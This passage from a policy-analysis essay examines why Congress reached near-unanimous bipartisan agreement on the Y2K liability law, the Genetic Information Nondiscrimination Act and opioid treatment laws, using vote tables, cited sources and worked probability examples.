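Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat, was among the fiercest critics of the main bill, but he had helped write the 1998 law and was sponsoring tax incentives for repairs. In a debate recorded in the Congressional Record's *Y2K Act* (1999), he called the earlier law the model to follow. He also argued that Yarsike, who had sued the seller of his cash registers and recovered his losses in a settlement, would have faced a series of legal obstacles under the new bill. Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, replied that hundreds of thousands of lawsuits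 would distract computer companies from fixing the problem. Both senators said they wanted more repairs but disagreed about whether the threat of lawsuits would encourage or hinder that work.

Negotiators reached a compromise with the White House on June 29. The main changes from the House bill were these:

| | House bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | Abolished | Kept for fraud and intentional harm, and for some shares that a plaintiff cannot collect |
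| Defense of having made reasonable efforts | Included | Dropped |
| Plaintiff who rejects a settlement and then does worse at trial | Pays the other side's legal fees | Does not |
| Lawsuits under securities laws | Covered | Excluded |

The final law capped punitive damages only for small defendants, such as businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees. The limit was $250,000 or three times the compensation for actual losses, whichever was less. Plaintiffs had to notify a company before suing and give it 30 days to respond. The law overrode conflicting state laws but did not apply to personal injuries or to failures after 2002 (Voteview's *106th Congress > Senate > Vote 196* (1999)).

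On July 1 the House approved the compromise 404–24, so the gap between the parties was at most about 12 points. The Senate approved it 81–18, with Republicans voting 52–2 in favor and Democrats 29–16 (U.S. Senate (1999), *Roll Call Vote 106th Congress*). That was a 32-point gap on a bill the Democratic president had agreed to sign. Joan Claybrook, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, accused the White House of selling out consumers and small businesses (Claybrook (1999), *Clinton/Gore Administration Sells Out Small Businesses, Consumers on Y2K Liability Bill*).

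Clinton probably found the law easier to accept because its scope was narrow. *Y2K Bill Sails Through House* (1999) reports that his chief of staff, John Podesta, told lawmakers that the administration would normally oppose many of the bill's provisions, but that Y2K was "unique and unprecedented." In his *Statement on Signing the Y2K Act* (1999), Clinton said that signing it did not mean he supported the same provisions in any other context.

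### Spending and failures

The federal government spent about $8.3 billion on Y2K, up from a first estimate of $2.3 billion. The Commerce Department estimated that American governments and businesses together spent about $100 billion, though private estimates ran as high as $225 billion. Some of this money paid for equipment that owners would eventually have bought anyway.

Hundreds of failures still occurred, most of them minor and brief. Medicare payments arrived late, some credit card companies billed customers twice, and emergency telephone lines had problems in several places. A spy satellite system worked poorly for a time, and the Hong Kong Futures Exchange had an outage. The full number is unknown because companies and governments had no reason to publicize their mistakes. Thirty-two countries officially reported no incidents, although reliable news services had reported many in some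 of them.

### Was the effort necessary?

In January 2000 Koskinen argued that the quiet New Year showed the repairs had worked, not that the danger had been small (USINFO, *What Happened to Y2K?*, 2000). But a quiet New Year could not show which explanation was right, because people would have expected one in either case.

Suppose someone had thought it equally likely that unrepaired computers would or would not cause serious damage. If the danger was real and owners made thorough repairs, the chance of a quiet New Year might be 90 percent. If the danger was never serious, it might be 99 percent. After a quiet New Year, the probability that the danger was real would be

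0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 0.48

which is almost where it started. If nobody had repaired anything, the chance of a quiet New Year despite a real danger might be only 5 percent. The same calculation would then give 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.99), or about 0.05, and the danger would look like a false alarm. Successful prevention makes a hazard look exaggerated because people remember the alarming forecasts and see the calm result, but few of them saw the repairs. They then judge the result as if nobody had done anything.

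Skeptics had a better argument when they pointed to countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia, which spent less per person than the United States and also escaped serious trouble. If those countries had depended on computers as much as the United States and had made few repairs, their experience would show what happens without a large effort.

The Senate committee doubted both assumptions. It noted that many analysts considered American systems more numerous, more complex and more closely connected than those abroad. Countries that started late could use American tools and experience, and many made more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realized. Multinational companies fixed their foreign operations. Some owners set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the problem, or switched to manual operation.

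These are good reasons not to treat Italy or Russia as a fair test, but the committee was hardly neutral, having spent two years urging people to act. Its reply also partly supports the skeptics, because if late repairs and manual backups worked so well, some American owners could probably have spent less. Experts also overestimated how many embedded chips, the small processors inside machinery, would fail. In late 1998 and early 1999 they expected 2 to 3 percent to fail, but tests late in 1999 pointed to 0.001 percent.

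The software fault was real, as Yarsike's cash registers showed. It is harder to tell how much of the $100 billion the country needed to spend, because nobody can test what would have happened if it had spent less.

### Deadline, known repair and self-interest

Both parties could use the date to argue for speed. In September 1998 Clinton urged Congress to act because "only 469 days remain" (*Statement on Senate Action on Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Legislation*, 1998). Two weeks later Constance Morella, a Maryland Republican, made the same case with 450 days left. Because the deadline was fixed, no one could keep asking for another year of research, as opponents of acid rain controls could.

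But a deadline does not produce agreement by itself. Budget deadlines regularly end in shutdowns, including those of 1995, when Koskinen coordinated the agencies' response. Congress can also extend a budget deadline, and each party may hope the other will be blamed for missing it. The parties fought hardest over Y2K in the spring of 1999, with less than a year left. But the approaching date probably helped them settle that June, since a law to prevent Y2K lawsuits would have been of little use if it had passed much later.

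Republicans and Democrats had little to argue about because the repair was already known. They did not disagree about how to fix a date field, and the work did not require a new tax or a permanent regulator. But a known repair can still divide the parties if one group has to pay for another's benefit. Utilities, for example, knew how to remove sulfur from their exhaust long before Congress agreed to require it.

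The owners' interest in fixing their own systems was probably the most important of the three. A bank that could not process payments would lose customers, so it had reason to pay for repairs without an order from Congress. The federal government's own spending was only about a twelfth of the national total. A company that had already sold a faulty system to someone else had less reason to fix it. Yarsike's supplier had his money, and much of its reason to compensate him for his losses was that he could sue.

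## Why did a genetic privacy law pass almost unanimously after thirteen years?

Unlike Y2K, genetic discrimination had no deadline, so opponents of a law against it could wait. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) stops health insurers and most employers from using people's genetic information against them. Louise Slaughter, a New York Democrat, introduced the first version in the House in 1995. The Senate passed the bill unanimously in 2003 and again in 2005, but the House did not vote on it until 2007.

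### A test that people were afraid to take

A genetic test can show that a healthy person may later become ill. *Genetic Information Non-Discrimination Act* (Slaughter, 2013) gives the example of Huntington's disease, which attacks the nervous system. Anyone who inherits one copy of the faulty gene will develop the disease, and each child of an affected parent has a 50 percent chance of inheriting the gene. Most genes only raise or lower the risk of a disease. Even so, a health insurer that learned of a raised risk might refuse coverage or charge more, and an employer might turn down someone who could become expensive to insure.

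Before 2008 there was only patchy evidence that genetic discrimination was common. In the 1970s employers and insurers discriminated against African Americans whose sickle cell test results had not stayed confidential. In 1998 a federal appeals court sided with workers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory who had sued over secret tests for syphilis, pregnancy and sickle cell genes. In 2000 railroad worker Gary Avary discovered that his employer, Burlington Northern Santa Fe, was secretly testing employees for a predisposition to carpal tunnel syndrome. The laboratory and railroad cases are better evidence of secret testing than of lost jobs. In a 1996 study by the Genetic Alliance, a coalition of health groups, 13 percent of respondents believed that they or their relatives had lost or been refused work because of a genetic condition, but nobody had checked whether they were right. *The law of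 genetic privacy* contrasts GINA with other civil rights laws because Congress meant it to prevent discrimination that people feared but researchers had not documented well.

The fear was better documented. *What Factors Impact upon a Woman's Decision to Undertake Genetic Cancer Testing?* cites a survey of 1,000 people in which nearly two-thirds said they would refuse genetic tests if employers and insurers could see the results. In another survey, most genetic counselors said they would not bill their insurer for their own genetic test, and 26 percent said they would take it under a false name.

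People do not always act as they tell pollsters they will, but some had already stayed away from research. According to Workplace Fairness' *A Bill For People With D.N.A*, Francis Collins, who led the Human Genome Project, described two breast cancer studies and one colon cancer study in which a third of the eligible people declined to take part after hearing that no federal law protected them. Some may have had other reasons, and the warning itself may have frightened a few.

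Fear of genetic discrimination gave the bill's supporters an answer to critics who called it premature. Suppose 900 people qualify for a study, insurers would penalize 9 of them, and 300 stay away out of fear. A law that reassures the 300 does far more good than the 9 cases would suggest. But it can reassure only people who have heard of it, and Slaughter cites a 2011 survey in which just 16 percent of Americans had. She also concedes that nobody had systematically measured discrimination or refusals before the law passed, which makes it very hard to tell whether the law reduced either.

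### A majority of sponsors and no vote

The first bill covered only health insurance. In 1996 Congress adopted part of the idea in a broader law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which stopped group plans from charging one member more because of genetics. A plan could still raise the price for the whole group, and insurers could still ask members for genetic information.

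By mid-1998 more than 200 House members had cosponsored a new version that closed these gaps. Slaughter then tried a discharge petition, which brings a bill to the floor without its committee's consent if 218 members sign. Majority-party members who sign one openly defy their leaders, and the petition did not get enough signatures. Some members also confused the bill with cloning, which they opposed on moral or religious grounds, and Slaughter spent years explaining the difference.

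In 1999 supporters added a ban on discrimination by employers to the bill. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce then led a coalition against it that included the National Association of Manufacturers. It argued that state laws, HIPAA and the Americans with Disabilities Act already protected workers enough, and warned that employers would face frivolous lawsuits and heavy damages for merely failing to file genetic information separately from other medical records. The first argument was weak, since the disability law did not explicitly cover healthy people who carry a mutation. The worry about paperwork was more reasonable, given how few cases of genetic discrimination anyone had documented.

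President Clinton banned genetic discrimination in civilian federal jobs in 2000, and President George W. Bush endorsed a law covering everyone else in June 2001. After the September 11 attacks, Congress put the subject aside for about two years. The table combines Slaughter's account with the National Human Genome Research Institute's *Timeline of the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA)*.

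| Congress | House cosponsors | House floor | Senate floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–96 | 76 | No vote | No vote |
| 1997–98 | Over 200 | No vote | No vote |
| 2003–04 | 242 | No vote | 95–0 |
| 2005–06 | 244 | No vote | 98–0 |
| 2007–08 | Over 200 | 420–3, then 414–1 | 95–0 |

More than half the House signed on to the bill in both 2003–04 and 2005–06, but it did not reach the floor either time. John Boehner, the Republican who chaired the education and workforce committee, held one hearing in 2004 and scheduled nothing further. Joe Barton blocked the bill in the energy and commerce committee, which he chaired. Slaughter says the employers' coalition persuaded both men not to advance it. In 2005 she let a Republican, Judy Biggert of Illinois, introduce the bill instead. That September, American Medical News (2005) reported that a unanimous Senate vote and a supportive president had not been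 enough to get the bill a House hearing.

A few well-placed people were therefore able to stop a bill that hardly anyone would vote against. The House never voted on it in those years, so its roll calls don't record this opposition. Rank-and-file members could cosponsor the bill and please patients' groups while their leaders protected employers from it.

### Coburn's hold

Slaughter suspects that the early Senate votes were easy because many senators knew the House would not act. Later events support her. After Democrats won both chambers in the 2006 elections, some senators began to openly oppose a bill that the Senate had passed 98–0. In January 2007 a Senate committee approved it 19–2, according to the Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Senate, House Committees Examine Genetic Discrimination*. The House passed it 420–3 in April. Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, then placed a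 hold on it, giving notice that he would object to bringing it up. He had already been in the Senate in February 2005, when no senator voted against the bill.

The Nation's *Banning Genetic Discrimination* attributes Coburn's hold to his long-standing dislike of laws that let people sue businesses and doctors. He also wanted to ensure the bill protected embryos and fetuses. That concern could have drawn the bill into the abortion fight, but supporters in both parties thought the text already covered embryos and fetuses, and small wording changes settled the matter. Coburn released his hold in early 2008. The Senate passed the bill 95–0 on April 24, and the House approved the amended version 414–1, as Scientific American's *Congress Passes Bill Barring Genetic Discrimination* reported. The gap in support between the parties was zero in the Senate and less than one percentage point in the House.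 Bush signed the bill on May 21.

Slaughter sponsored the bill and was a Democrat, so she is not a neutral source for claims against Republican chairmen. But the House passed the bill less than four months after the chairmen lost their posts.

### What the law left out

Under GINA, a health insurer may not use genetic information to refuse coverage or set premiums, and may not require a genetic test. Employers with at least 15 workers may not use genetic information in hiring, firing or promotion and, with a few exceptions, may not request or buy it. Family medical history counts as genetic information. States may keep stronger rules.

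Protection stops once a doctor diagnoses the disease. The negotiators thought it especially unfair to penalize people for an illness they might never get. They also worried that privacy rules after diagnosis would keep doctors from sharing information needed for treatment.

The law also leaves out life, disability and long-term-care insurance. Slaughter defends this omission with an argument that economists call adverse selection. Suppose 1,000 people each buy $100,000 of life insurance for ten years. Ten carry a mutation that gives them a 50 percent chance of dying in that time, and the other 990 have a 1 percent chance. The insurer expects 14.9 deaths, so it must charge each customer $1,490 to break even. Now suppose the ten learn their results, the insurer may not ask about them, and each of the ten buys $500,000 of cover. The price per $100,000 becomes

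($990,000 + $2,500,000) / 1,040 ≈ $3,356

The other customers each expect to cost the insurer only $1,000, so many of them will leave, and the price will rise again. Health insurance is less exposed to this problem because it mostly pays for care as people need it, and nobody can collect five times for the same treatment.

### Did narrowness buy the votes?

The concessions clearly reduced resistance. Life insurers had nothing to lose from the final bill, and more than 40 states already restricted how insurers could use genetic information. By 2008 major insurance groups supported the bill, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Senate Passes Genetic Information Bill* (2008). Slaughter complains that insurers and the Chamber of Commerce had insisted on narrower language year after year.

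In 2010 the Affordable Care Act (ACA) banned health insurers from turning away people who were already ill, whom GINA had left unprotected. It became law without a single Republican vote. The comparison with GINA is loose because the ACA did much more than that, but its protection for the sick was part of an expensive remedy that Republicans opposed, while stopping insurers from using genetic predictions against healthy people cost very little.

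The bill's narrow scope explains the timing less well. A bill on health insurance alone had stalled in 1998. Negotiators agreed to leave out life insurance sometime between 2001 and 2004, yet House leaders kept blocking the bill until they lost their majority. The employers' coalition was still writing to Congress against it in January 2007. The limits on the bill probably turned a comfortable majority into a nearly unanimous one, but it took a change of party control to bring the bill to a House vote.

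### Is genetic information special?

*Epigenetic Discrimination* traces much of the public concern about genetic privacy to a few high-profile incidents. Some scholars object to giving genetic information more protection than other medical information (genetic exceptionalism) because people with similar risks can end up with different rights. GINA protects a healthy woman whose genes raise her risk of heart disease, but not one whose blood pressure raises it. Its drafters ran into the same problem with diagnosed illness. If they had extended protection past diagnosis, the law would have covered a child born with epilepsy but not one who developed it after a head injury.

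Defenders can reply that nobody chooses their genes or can change them, and that a test result also reveals something about relatives who never agreed to it. These arguments also had political appeal. Slaughter stressed that every person is thought to carry dozens of genetic flaws, so any voter could imagine becoming a victim, and no one could blame the victims for their behavior. Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, called GINA a civil rights bill. Bush said that genetic discrimination violated the country's belief in "equal treatment and individual merit." Each could support the same text for reasons that appealed to his own party. But the shared risk explains the lopsided votes better than their timing, because everyone carried the same flaws in 1998, when the House would not vote.

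Some states have since gone further. A California law that took effect in 2011 covers housing, mortgage lending and education, and applies to employers with as few as five workers. In January 2027, Illinois will extend its genetic privacy law to tests for biomarkers, such as blood proteins that can reveal Alzheimer's disease before symptoms appear. The Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's* credits the extension's passage to strong support from both parties.

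### The wellness bill of 2017

GINA lets employers collect genetic information through voluntary wellness programs. In 2010 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law's employment rules, decided that a program is not voluntary if it penalizes people who don't take part. In 2016 it allowed some financial incentives, but still not in exchange for workers' own genetic information.

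In March 2017 Virginia Foxx, a North Carolina Republican, introduced a bill under which any program that followed the ACA's wellness rules would automatically comply with the relevant parts of GINA. All five cosponsors were Republicans, according to ProPublica's *H.R.1313*. Her committee, House Education and the Workforce, approved it on a party-line vote, with 22 Republicans in favor and 17 Democrats against, the Petrie-Flom Center (2017) reported. The committee Democrats' *Minority Views* (2017) warned that workers could lose up to 30 percent of a family premium for keeping medical information private. That would be $5,400 on a plan costing $18,000 a year. Republicans also voted down amendments that would have stopped employers from selling the information or using it to hire and fire.

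The Republican majority on the House Committee on Education and the Workforce presented the *Preserving Employee Wellness Programs Act* (2017) as a clarification that would remove a conflict between federal rules and help control health costs. The Petrie-Flom Center thought the bill might be less far-reaching than critics feared, because existing law already let wellness programs collect some health data. Agreement was harder because other House committees were considering a Republican plan to replace the ACA that same week. The bill never reached the floor and died at the end of 2018. Neither party proposed to repeal GINA, but they disagreed over how much it should cost a worker to refuse an employer's questions, which was close to the old dispute between employers and the law's supporters.

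### 23andMe's bankruptcy

GINA restricts insurers and employers, but it does not regulate what consumer testing companies do with their customers' DNA. That gap became urgent in March 2025, when 23andMe, which sold ancestry and health tests by mail, filed for bankruptcy and tried to sell its assets, including nearly 15 million genetic profiles. Hackers had obtained data on 6.9 million customers in 2023. Members of both parties questioned the company's co-founder, Anne Wojcicki, at a House hearing, and 28 state attorneys general sued the same day to stop any transfer without customers' consent, according to Lawfare. The data went to TTAM, a nonprofit that Wojcicki had set up. Public Citizen, a consumer group, doubted that TTAM would keep its privacy promises if its leadership or funding changed.

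Senators John Cornyn and Chuck Grassley, both Republicans, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the Don't Sell My DNA Act that May. Bankruptcy law gives special treatment to personal details such as names and Social Security numbers, but its list omits DNA. The bill would add genetic information to that list, require written consent before a sale, and make the bankrupt company delete whatever it did not sell (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, *Don't Sell My DNA Act*, 2026). Lofgren, a California Democrat, sponsors the House version with Ben Cline, a Virginia Republican. Republican Bill Cassidy and Democrat Gary Peters had introduced a broader bill on genetic testing companies a few weeks before the bankruptcy.

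None of these bills has come close to passing. PolicyRisk's *Don't Sell My DNA Act* listed no roll-call votes on the Senate version of that bill as of August 2026, and the other two were still in committee in June. All three will expire unless Congress passes them before its term ends in early January 2027. Starks (2026) reported in *House and Senate members propose legislation for CISA to step up cyber* that members of both parties proposed another bill in September that would direct the federal cybersecurity agency to help protect biotechnology firms and genomic data.

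Republicans have proposed a broader national privacy standard, which has divided Congress more openly. At a House hearing in June 2026, opponents argued that it favored companies over consumers, according to Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill*. The genetic bills, like GINA, are narrow enough to attract sponsors from both parties, but they have not had a vote yet either.

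States have moved faster. South Dakota passed a law on consumer genetic testing companies in 2026, and Utah restricted foreign adversaries' access to genetic data (Inside Privacy, *Utah and South Dakota Enact Genetic Privacy Laws as Other States Advance*, 2026). Wisconsin's governor vetoed a bill similar to Utah's because it might hinder medical research. In July, 42 attorneys general announced an $18 million settlement with 23andMe's bankruptcy estate over the company's 2023 data breach (Vermont Business Magazine, *Vermont AG joins multistate genetic data breach settlement in 23andMe bankruptcy*, 2026). California reached its own $6 million settlement in October, subject to court approval (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures $6 Million Settlement in 23andMe Litigation*, 2026).

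## Did treating addiction as a disease unite the parties on opioids?

Many Americans had long blamed drug users for their addictions, but between 2016 and 2018 Congress passed three laws that expanded addiction treatment, with hardly any opposition in either party. The popular explanation that politicians had come to see addiction as a disease is partly right, but Congress was about as united in 1986, when it set long prison terms for crack cocaine. The parties have also disagreed since then about who should pay for treatment and how harshly to punish dealers.

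### A pill sold as safe

Opioids relieve pain by acting on the same receptors in the brain as morphine. They also slow breathing, which is how an overdose kills. The crisis began with a legal product, OxyContin, a tablet that Purdue Pharma designed to release a large dose of the opioid oxycodone over about 12 hours. When the Food and Drug Administration approved the drug in 1995, it allowed a label saying that slow absorption was believed to make abuse less likely. No clinical study had shown this, and users could defeat the design by crushing the tablet. Purdue's sales staff told doctors that OxyContin was less addictive than other opioids, and in 2007 a Purdue company pleaded guilty to misbranding the drug.

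Deaths from painkillers rose first, followed by waves of deaths from heroin and illegal fentanyl (Washington Examiner, *Overdose deaths fell to pre-pandemic levels in 2025, CDC says*, 2026). In 2010 Purdue made its tablets harder to crush, and many dependent users switched to heroin, which was cheaper. Dealers then began adding fentanyl, a synthetic opioid so strong that a few milligrams can kill. A Chinese ban on producing fentanyl helped shift manufacturing to Mexico (Dasgupta, *Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths*, 2026). By 2023 synthetic opioids were involved in about 69 percent of overdose deaths, and annual deaths from all drug overdoses were about six times the 1999 number (CDC, *About Overdose Prevention*).

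As the crisis shifted from prescription pills to fentanyl, politicians could blame different people. A patient addicted to prescribed pills was the victim of a drug company and perhaps a careless doctor. Fentanyl came from smugglers, which made it easier to treat the crisis as a crime and border problem.

### Deaths in both parties' states

In 2016, West Virginia had the country's highest overdose death rate, about 52 per 100,000 people. Ohio, New Hampshire and Pennsylvania came next among the states, at 38 or 39. Donald Trump won West Virginia, Ohio and Pennsylvania, and Hillary Clinton won New Hampshire. Kentucky, Maryland and Massachusetts had rates of about 33, and of those three only Kentucky voted for Trump.

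Members of both parties therefore heard from grieving families at home. Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, sponsored the first of the treatment laws, which had 44 cosponsors (*S.524*, 2016). Its leading Republican supporters included Rob Portman of Ohio and Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire, who both faced re-election in 2016. Robert Latta, an Ohio Republican, later told the House that people who had once only heard about addiction now personally knew someone affected (Congressional Record).

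Opioids did not set the states that suffered against the states that would have to pay, as acid rain had, which probably made agreement easier. But widely shared harm is not enough to produce agreement. COVID-19 also killed people in every part of the country, and the parties soon fought over masks, closures and vaccines. Those measures called for nearly everyone to change their behavior, while grants for addiction treatment required almost nothing of most voters.

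### What the treatment laws did

The Comprehensive Addiction and Recovery Act (CARA) of July 2016 authorized $103 million a year for treatment, training and enforcement programs at the Justice Department. It authorized another $25 million a year to expand addiction services and treatment with medication, according to Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *House Passes Compromise Bill to Address Opioid Abuse* (2016). The act only permitted this spending, and Congress still had to provide the money separately. Child Welfare League of America's *Senate adopts CARA, goes to President for signature* reports that Democrats had wanted about $920 million in new funding. AAMC (2016), an association of medical schools, noted that Democrats in both chambers complained about the missing money. They voted for the bill anyway, and the only two senators against it were conservative Republicans, Mike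 Lee and Ben Sasse.

More money came that December in the 21st Century Cures Act, which set aside $1 billion for grants to states over two years. Congress had to appropriate each year's $500 million and supplied the first installment in a temporary spending bill (American Society of Addiction Medicine (2021)). The grants were a small part of a $6.3 billion package meant mainly to speed the development of new medical treatments (Parks, *$1 billion opioids package passed with "Cures" bill*). The vote on that package is therefore weaker evidence of agreement on opioids than the vote on CARA.

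The SUPPORT Act of 2018 continued the $500 million a year and created grants for recovery centers, according to Congressional Digest's *Congress Approves Opioid Package* (2018). It also established coverage under Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, for the three main medicines for opioid addiction: methadone, buprenorphine and naltrexone (Filter's *Trump Revives SUPPORT Act Funding Treatment and Recovery Programs* (2025)).

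Doctors, counties, treatment centers and police all stood to gain from these laws, and no organized group stood to lose much. According to Jochim's account of party conflict, both parties have the least reason to disagree in such cases. The laws also left it largely to the courts to make the drug industry pay, and states and local governments eventually won settlements worth more than $50 billion.

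Agreement between the parties on opioids did not always mean doing more about them. In April 2016, three months before CARA, Congress helped part of the industry by passing a law that raised the standard the Drug Enforcement Administration had to meet before it could immediately stop a distributor's opioid shipments. Neither chamber held a recorded vote, and the law drew little notice until *The Washington Post* and *60 Minutes* investigated it the next year.

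### Prison terms for crack and fentanyl

In June 1986 the college basketball star Len Bias died of a cocaine overdose. Within months a Democratic House and a Republican Senate passed the Anti-Drug Abuse Act, and President Reagan signed it just before the midterm elections. The law created mandatory minimum sentences, including at least five years in prison for dealing 5 grams of crack or 500 grams of powder cocaine. It also paid for treatment and prevention, but it is known for its penalties, which fell mostly on Black defendants.

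Congress returned to mandatory minimums in the HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025. Chemists can alter fentanyl slightly to make a new drug that existing bans do not name. Congress had repeatedly extended a temporary ban on all such variants, and the act made it permanent. The minimum sentence is now five years for 10 grams, according to Sen. Gallego's office, and ten years for 100 grams (Congress Docket's *On Passage* (2025)).

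| Law | Main approach | House | Senate | Party gap in the House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Drug Abuse Act, 1986 | Prison terms | 392–16 | 97–2 | At most 10 points |
| CARA, 2016 | Treatment | 407–5 | 92–2 | At most 3 points |
| Cures Act, 2016 | Medical research, with some treatment | 392–26 | 94–5 | At most 15 points |
| SUPPORT Act, 2018 | Treatment | 393–8 | 98–1 | At most 5 points |
| HALT Fentanyl Act, 2025 | Prison terms | 321–104 | 84–16 | 49 points |
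| SUPPORT Act renewal, 2025 | Treatment | 366–57 | Unanimous consent | 2 points |

The 1986 votes are those on first passage. The "at most" figures assume that every opponent belonged to the smaller party.

The 1986 row seriously weakens the claim that the disease view produced the agreement. When most politicians described drug users as criminals, the parties agreed on punishment about as readily as they later agreed on treatment. In both periods the public was alarmed, an election was near, and neither party wanted to look indifferent.

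The HALT vote suggests that the disease view played a more limited role. Republicans supported the bill 217–1, while Democrats split 104–103, according to House Republican Cloakroom's *Thursday, June 12th, 2025* (2025). Aloha State Daily's *CONGRESS WATCH* (2025) reported that Democratic opponents objected to using criminal penalties against a health problem. Frank Pallone of New Jersey complained that the bill treated people who possess fentanyl like people who sell it. The mandatory minimum sentences apply only to people who make a drug, sell it or hold it in order to sell, but prosecutors can use the quantity as evidence that someone planned to sell. Filter's *Trump Signs HALT Fentanyl Act Into Law* adds that some of the banned variants are weaker than fentanyl.

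Many Democrats had also turned against mandatory minimums after seeing the effects of the crack laws. So treating addiction as a disease may have helped both parties support treatment while making prison terms more divisive than they had been in 1986. Most House Republicans saw no conflict between treatment and prison terms, since 188 of them had voted for the treatment renewal a week before they voted on HALT.

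### Can a sympathetic story change minds?

Survey experiments can test part of the disease explanation. The political scientist Tanika Raychaudhuri described one set in the Niskanen Center's *How race makes us less punitive on opioid policy*. She and her colleagues randomly varied how sympathetically news coverage portrayed opioid users and whether the users were Black or white, then asked white Americans about policy. Sympathetic coverage raised support for treatment, and more so when the users were white.

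This shows that the way people hear about addiction can affect what they want done about it, but not that sympathy brings the parties together. If a story raised support for treatment from 80 to 90 percent among Democrats and from 60 to 70 percent among Republicans, the gap would still be 20 points. A sympathetic story would narrow the gap only if it moved Republicans more than Democrats.

Support also depended on who would pay for treatment. For *Concentrated Burdens* (2019), de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson surveyed a national sample in August and September 2018, while Congress was finishing the SUPPORT Act. Most people supported funding treatment with a tax that redistributed money from richer to poorer people. Fewer supported taxing communities according to their overdose rates. Republicans favored the redistributive plan less than Democrats did, but self-interest closed more than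 half of that gap among lower-income Republicans, who stood to gain from the plan.

In an experiment in the same survey, people across the political spectrum were less supportive of a proposed treatment clinic when it was closer to their homes. Members of Congress could avoid this opposition by sending grants to the states and letting local officials choose the sites.

### Did white victims draw more sympathy?

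Many scholars and advocates think Congress chose treatment because so many of the victims were white. *Racism in the War on Drugs* reports that roughly 80 percent of people who died of opioid overdoses were white, and quotes the researcher Nazgol Ghandnoosh as arguing that this helped white Americans relate to the problem. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Effects of Drug Control Policies on Individual and Community Health* (2023), Marc Mauer, a longtime critic of mass incarceration, cited research showing that support for punishment rises when people think Black people are responsible for a crime. *The Real Opioid Emergency*, an opinion article archived by News Sniffer, points to Vermont's governor, who in 2014 devoted an entire annual address to heroin and urged a mostly white electorate to see addiction as a public health crisis.

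The best experimental evidence comes from de Benedictis-Kessner and Hankinson (2024), in *How the Identity of Substance Users Shapes Public Opinion on Opioid Policy*. In a preregistered experiment, they varied the photographs and details in news stories about opioid users. People were more supportive of treatment when the user shared their race. The user's gender and home area mattered much less, according to Harvard Kennedy School. Support also depended on whether the user had started on prescription pills or heroin, because people assigned blame differently. Since most voters are white, a preference for one's own race would on balance favor white users, even if Black and white respondents were equally biased.

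That makes the argument about race plausible, but the crack and opioid epidemics differed in other ways. Many opioid users began with a doctor's prescription, while people associated crack with street violence. By 2016 doctors could prescribe buprenorphine for opioid addiction, but no comparable medicine existed for cocaine. By then the country had also had thirty years to see the harm mass imprisonment caused.

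The actions of police and courts also fit the argument poorly. In *A Kinder, Gentler Drug War?*, Beckett and Brydolf-Horwitz (2020) examined state sentencing laws, arrests and imprisonment. They had expected white drug users to benefit most from any retreat from punishment, but The Society Pages reports that drug arrests fell more sharply among Black people. Racial disparities shrank but remained large, and the drug war eased only modestly overall. Kohler-Hausmann notes that about twenty states let prosecutors bring murder charges against people who supplied the drugs in a fatal overdose, and that the accused was often a friend or relative who used drugs with the victim. Many people, including white people, were therefore still punished during the opioid years.

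The victims also changed, and since 2020 Black Americans have died of overdoses at a higher rate than white Americans. Congress still renewed the treatment programs, although by then organized groups in every state were defending the funding. Race probably influenced how quickly politicians turned to treatment, but it doesn't explain why they kept supporting it.

### The fight over Medicaid

The SUPPORT Act's authorizations began to lapse in September 2023, though Congress kept funding many of the programs. President Trump signed a renewal in December 2025 that extends the authorizations through fiscal year 2030. Among other things, it pays for residential treatment for pregnant women, training for first responders and student loan repayment for addiction workers, according to *Congress passes SUPPORT Act reauthorization* (Freel, 2025).

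When the House passed the renewal that June, 27 Republicans and 30 Democrats voted no (House Republican Cloakroom's *Wednesday June 4th 2025* (2025)). The party gap was only 2 points, but the opponents objected to different things. Some conservatives thought the bill did too little to stop waste. Paul Larkin of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that it set no standard for judging whether a program had succeeded (Adams's *House Anti-Opioids Bill Easily Passes Despite Unexpected Opposition* (2025)).

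Pallone and other Democrats supported the programs but said the administration was destroying the agency that ran them, the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA), which had lost about half its staff. House Republicans had also just voted to cut Medicaid, which Pallone said covers 40 percent of Americans with opioid addiction. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who sponsored the bill, replied that voting against the programs was a strange way to show support for them. In *House votes to reauthorize the SUPPORT Act*, Partnership to End Addiction favored the renewal but thought the cuts would matter far more.

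The disagreement showed in the vote on an amendment to the bill. States can get federal permission to test new Medicaid services if the test doesn't raise federal spending. The amendment, from Colorado Democrat Brittany Pettersen, would have required officials to count later savings (House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 2483*). For example, if a state spent $10 million on addiction treatment and later saved $8 million in emergency care, the test would count as costing $2 million. All 211 Democrats who voted supported the amendment, as did 2 of 215 Republicans, and it failed on a 213–213 tie. The parties' levels of support differed by 99 percentage points on the amendment but by only 2 on the bill, which the House voted on the same day.

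The next month Trump signed a budget law that made large cuts to Medicaid. No Democrat in either chamber supported it. The law exempts people with addictions from its new work requirements, though some may have trouble proving they are exempt. Both parties could call addiction a disease and still disagree about public health insurance, as they had for decades.

### Harm reduction and the border

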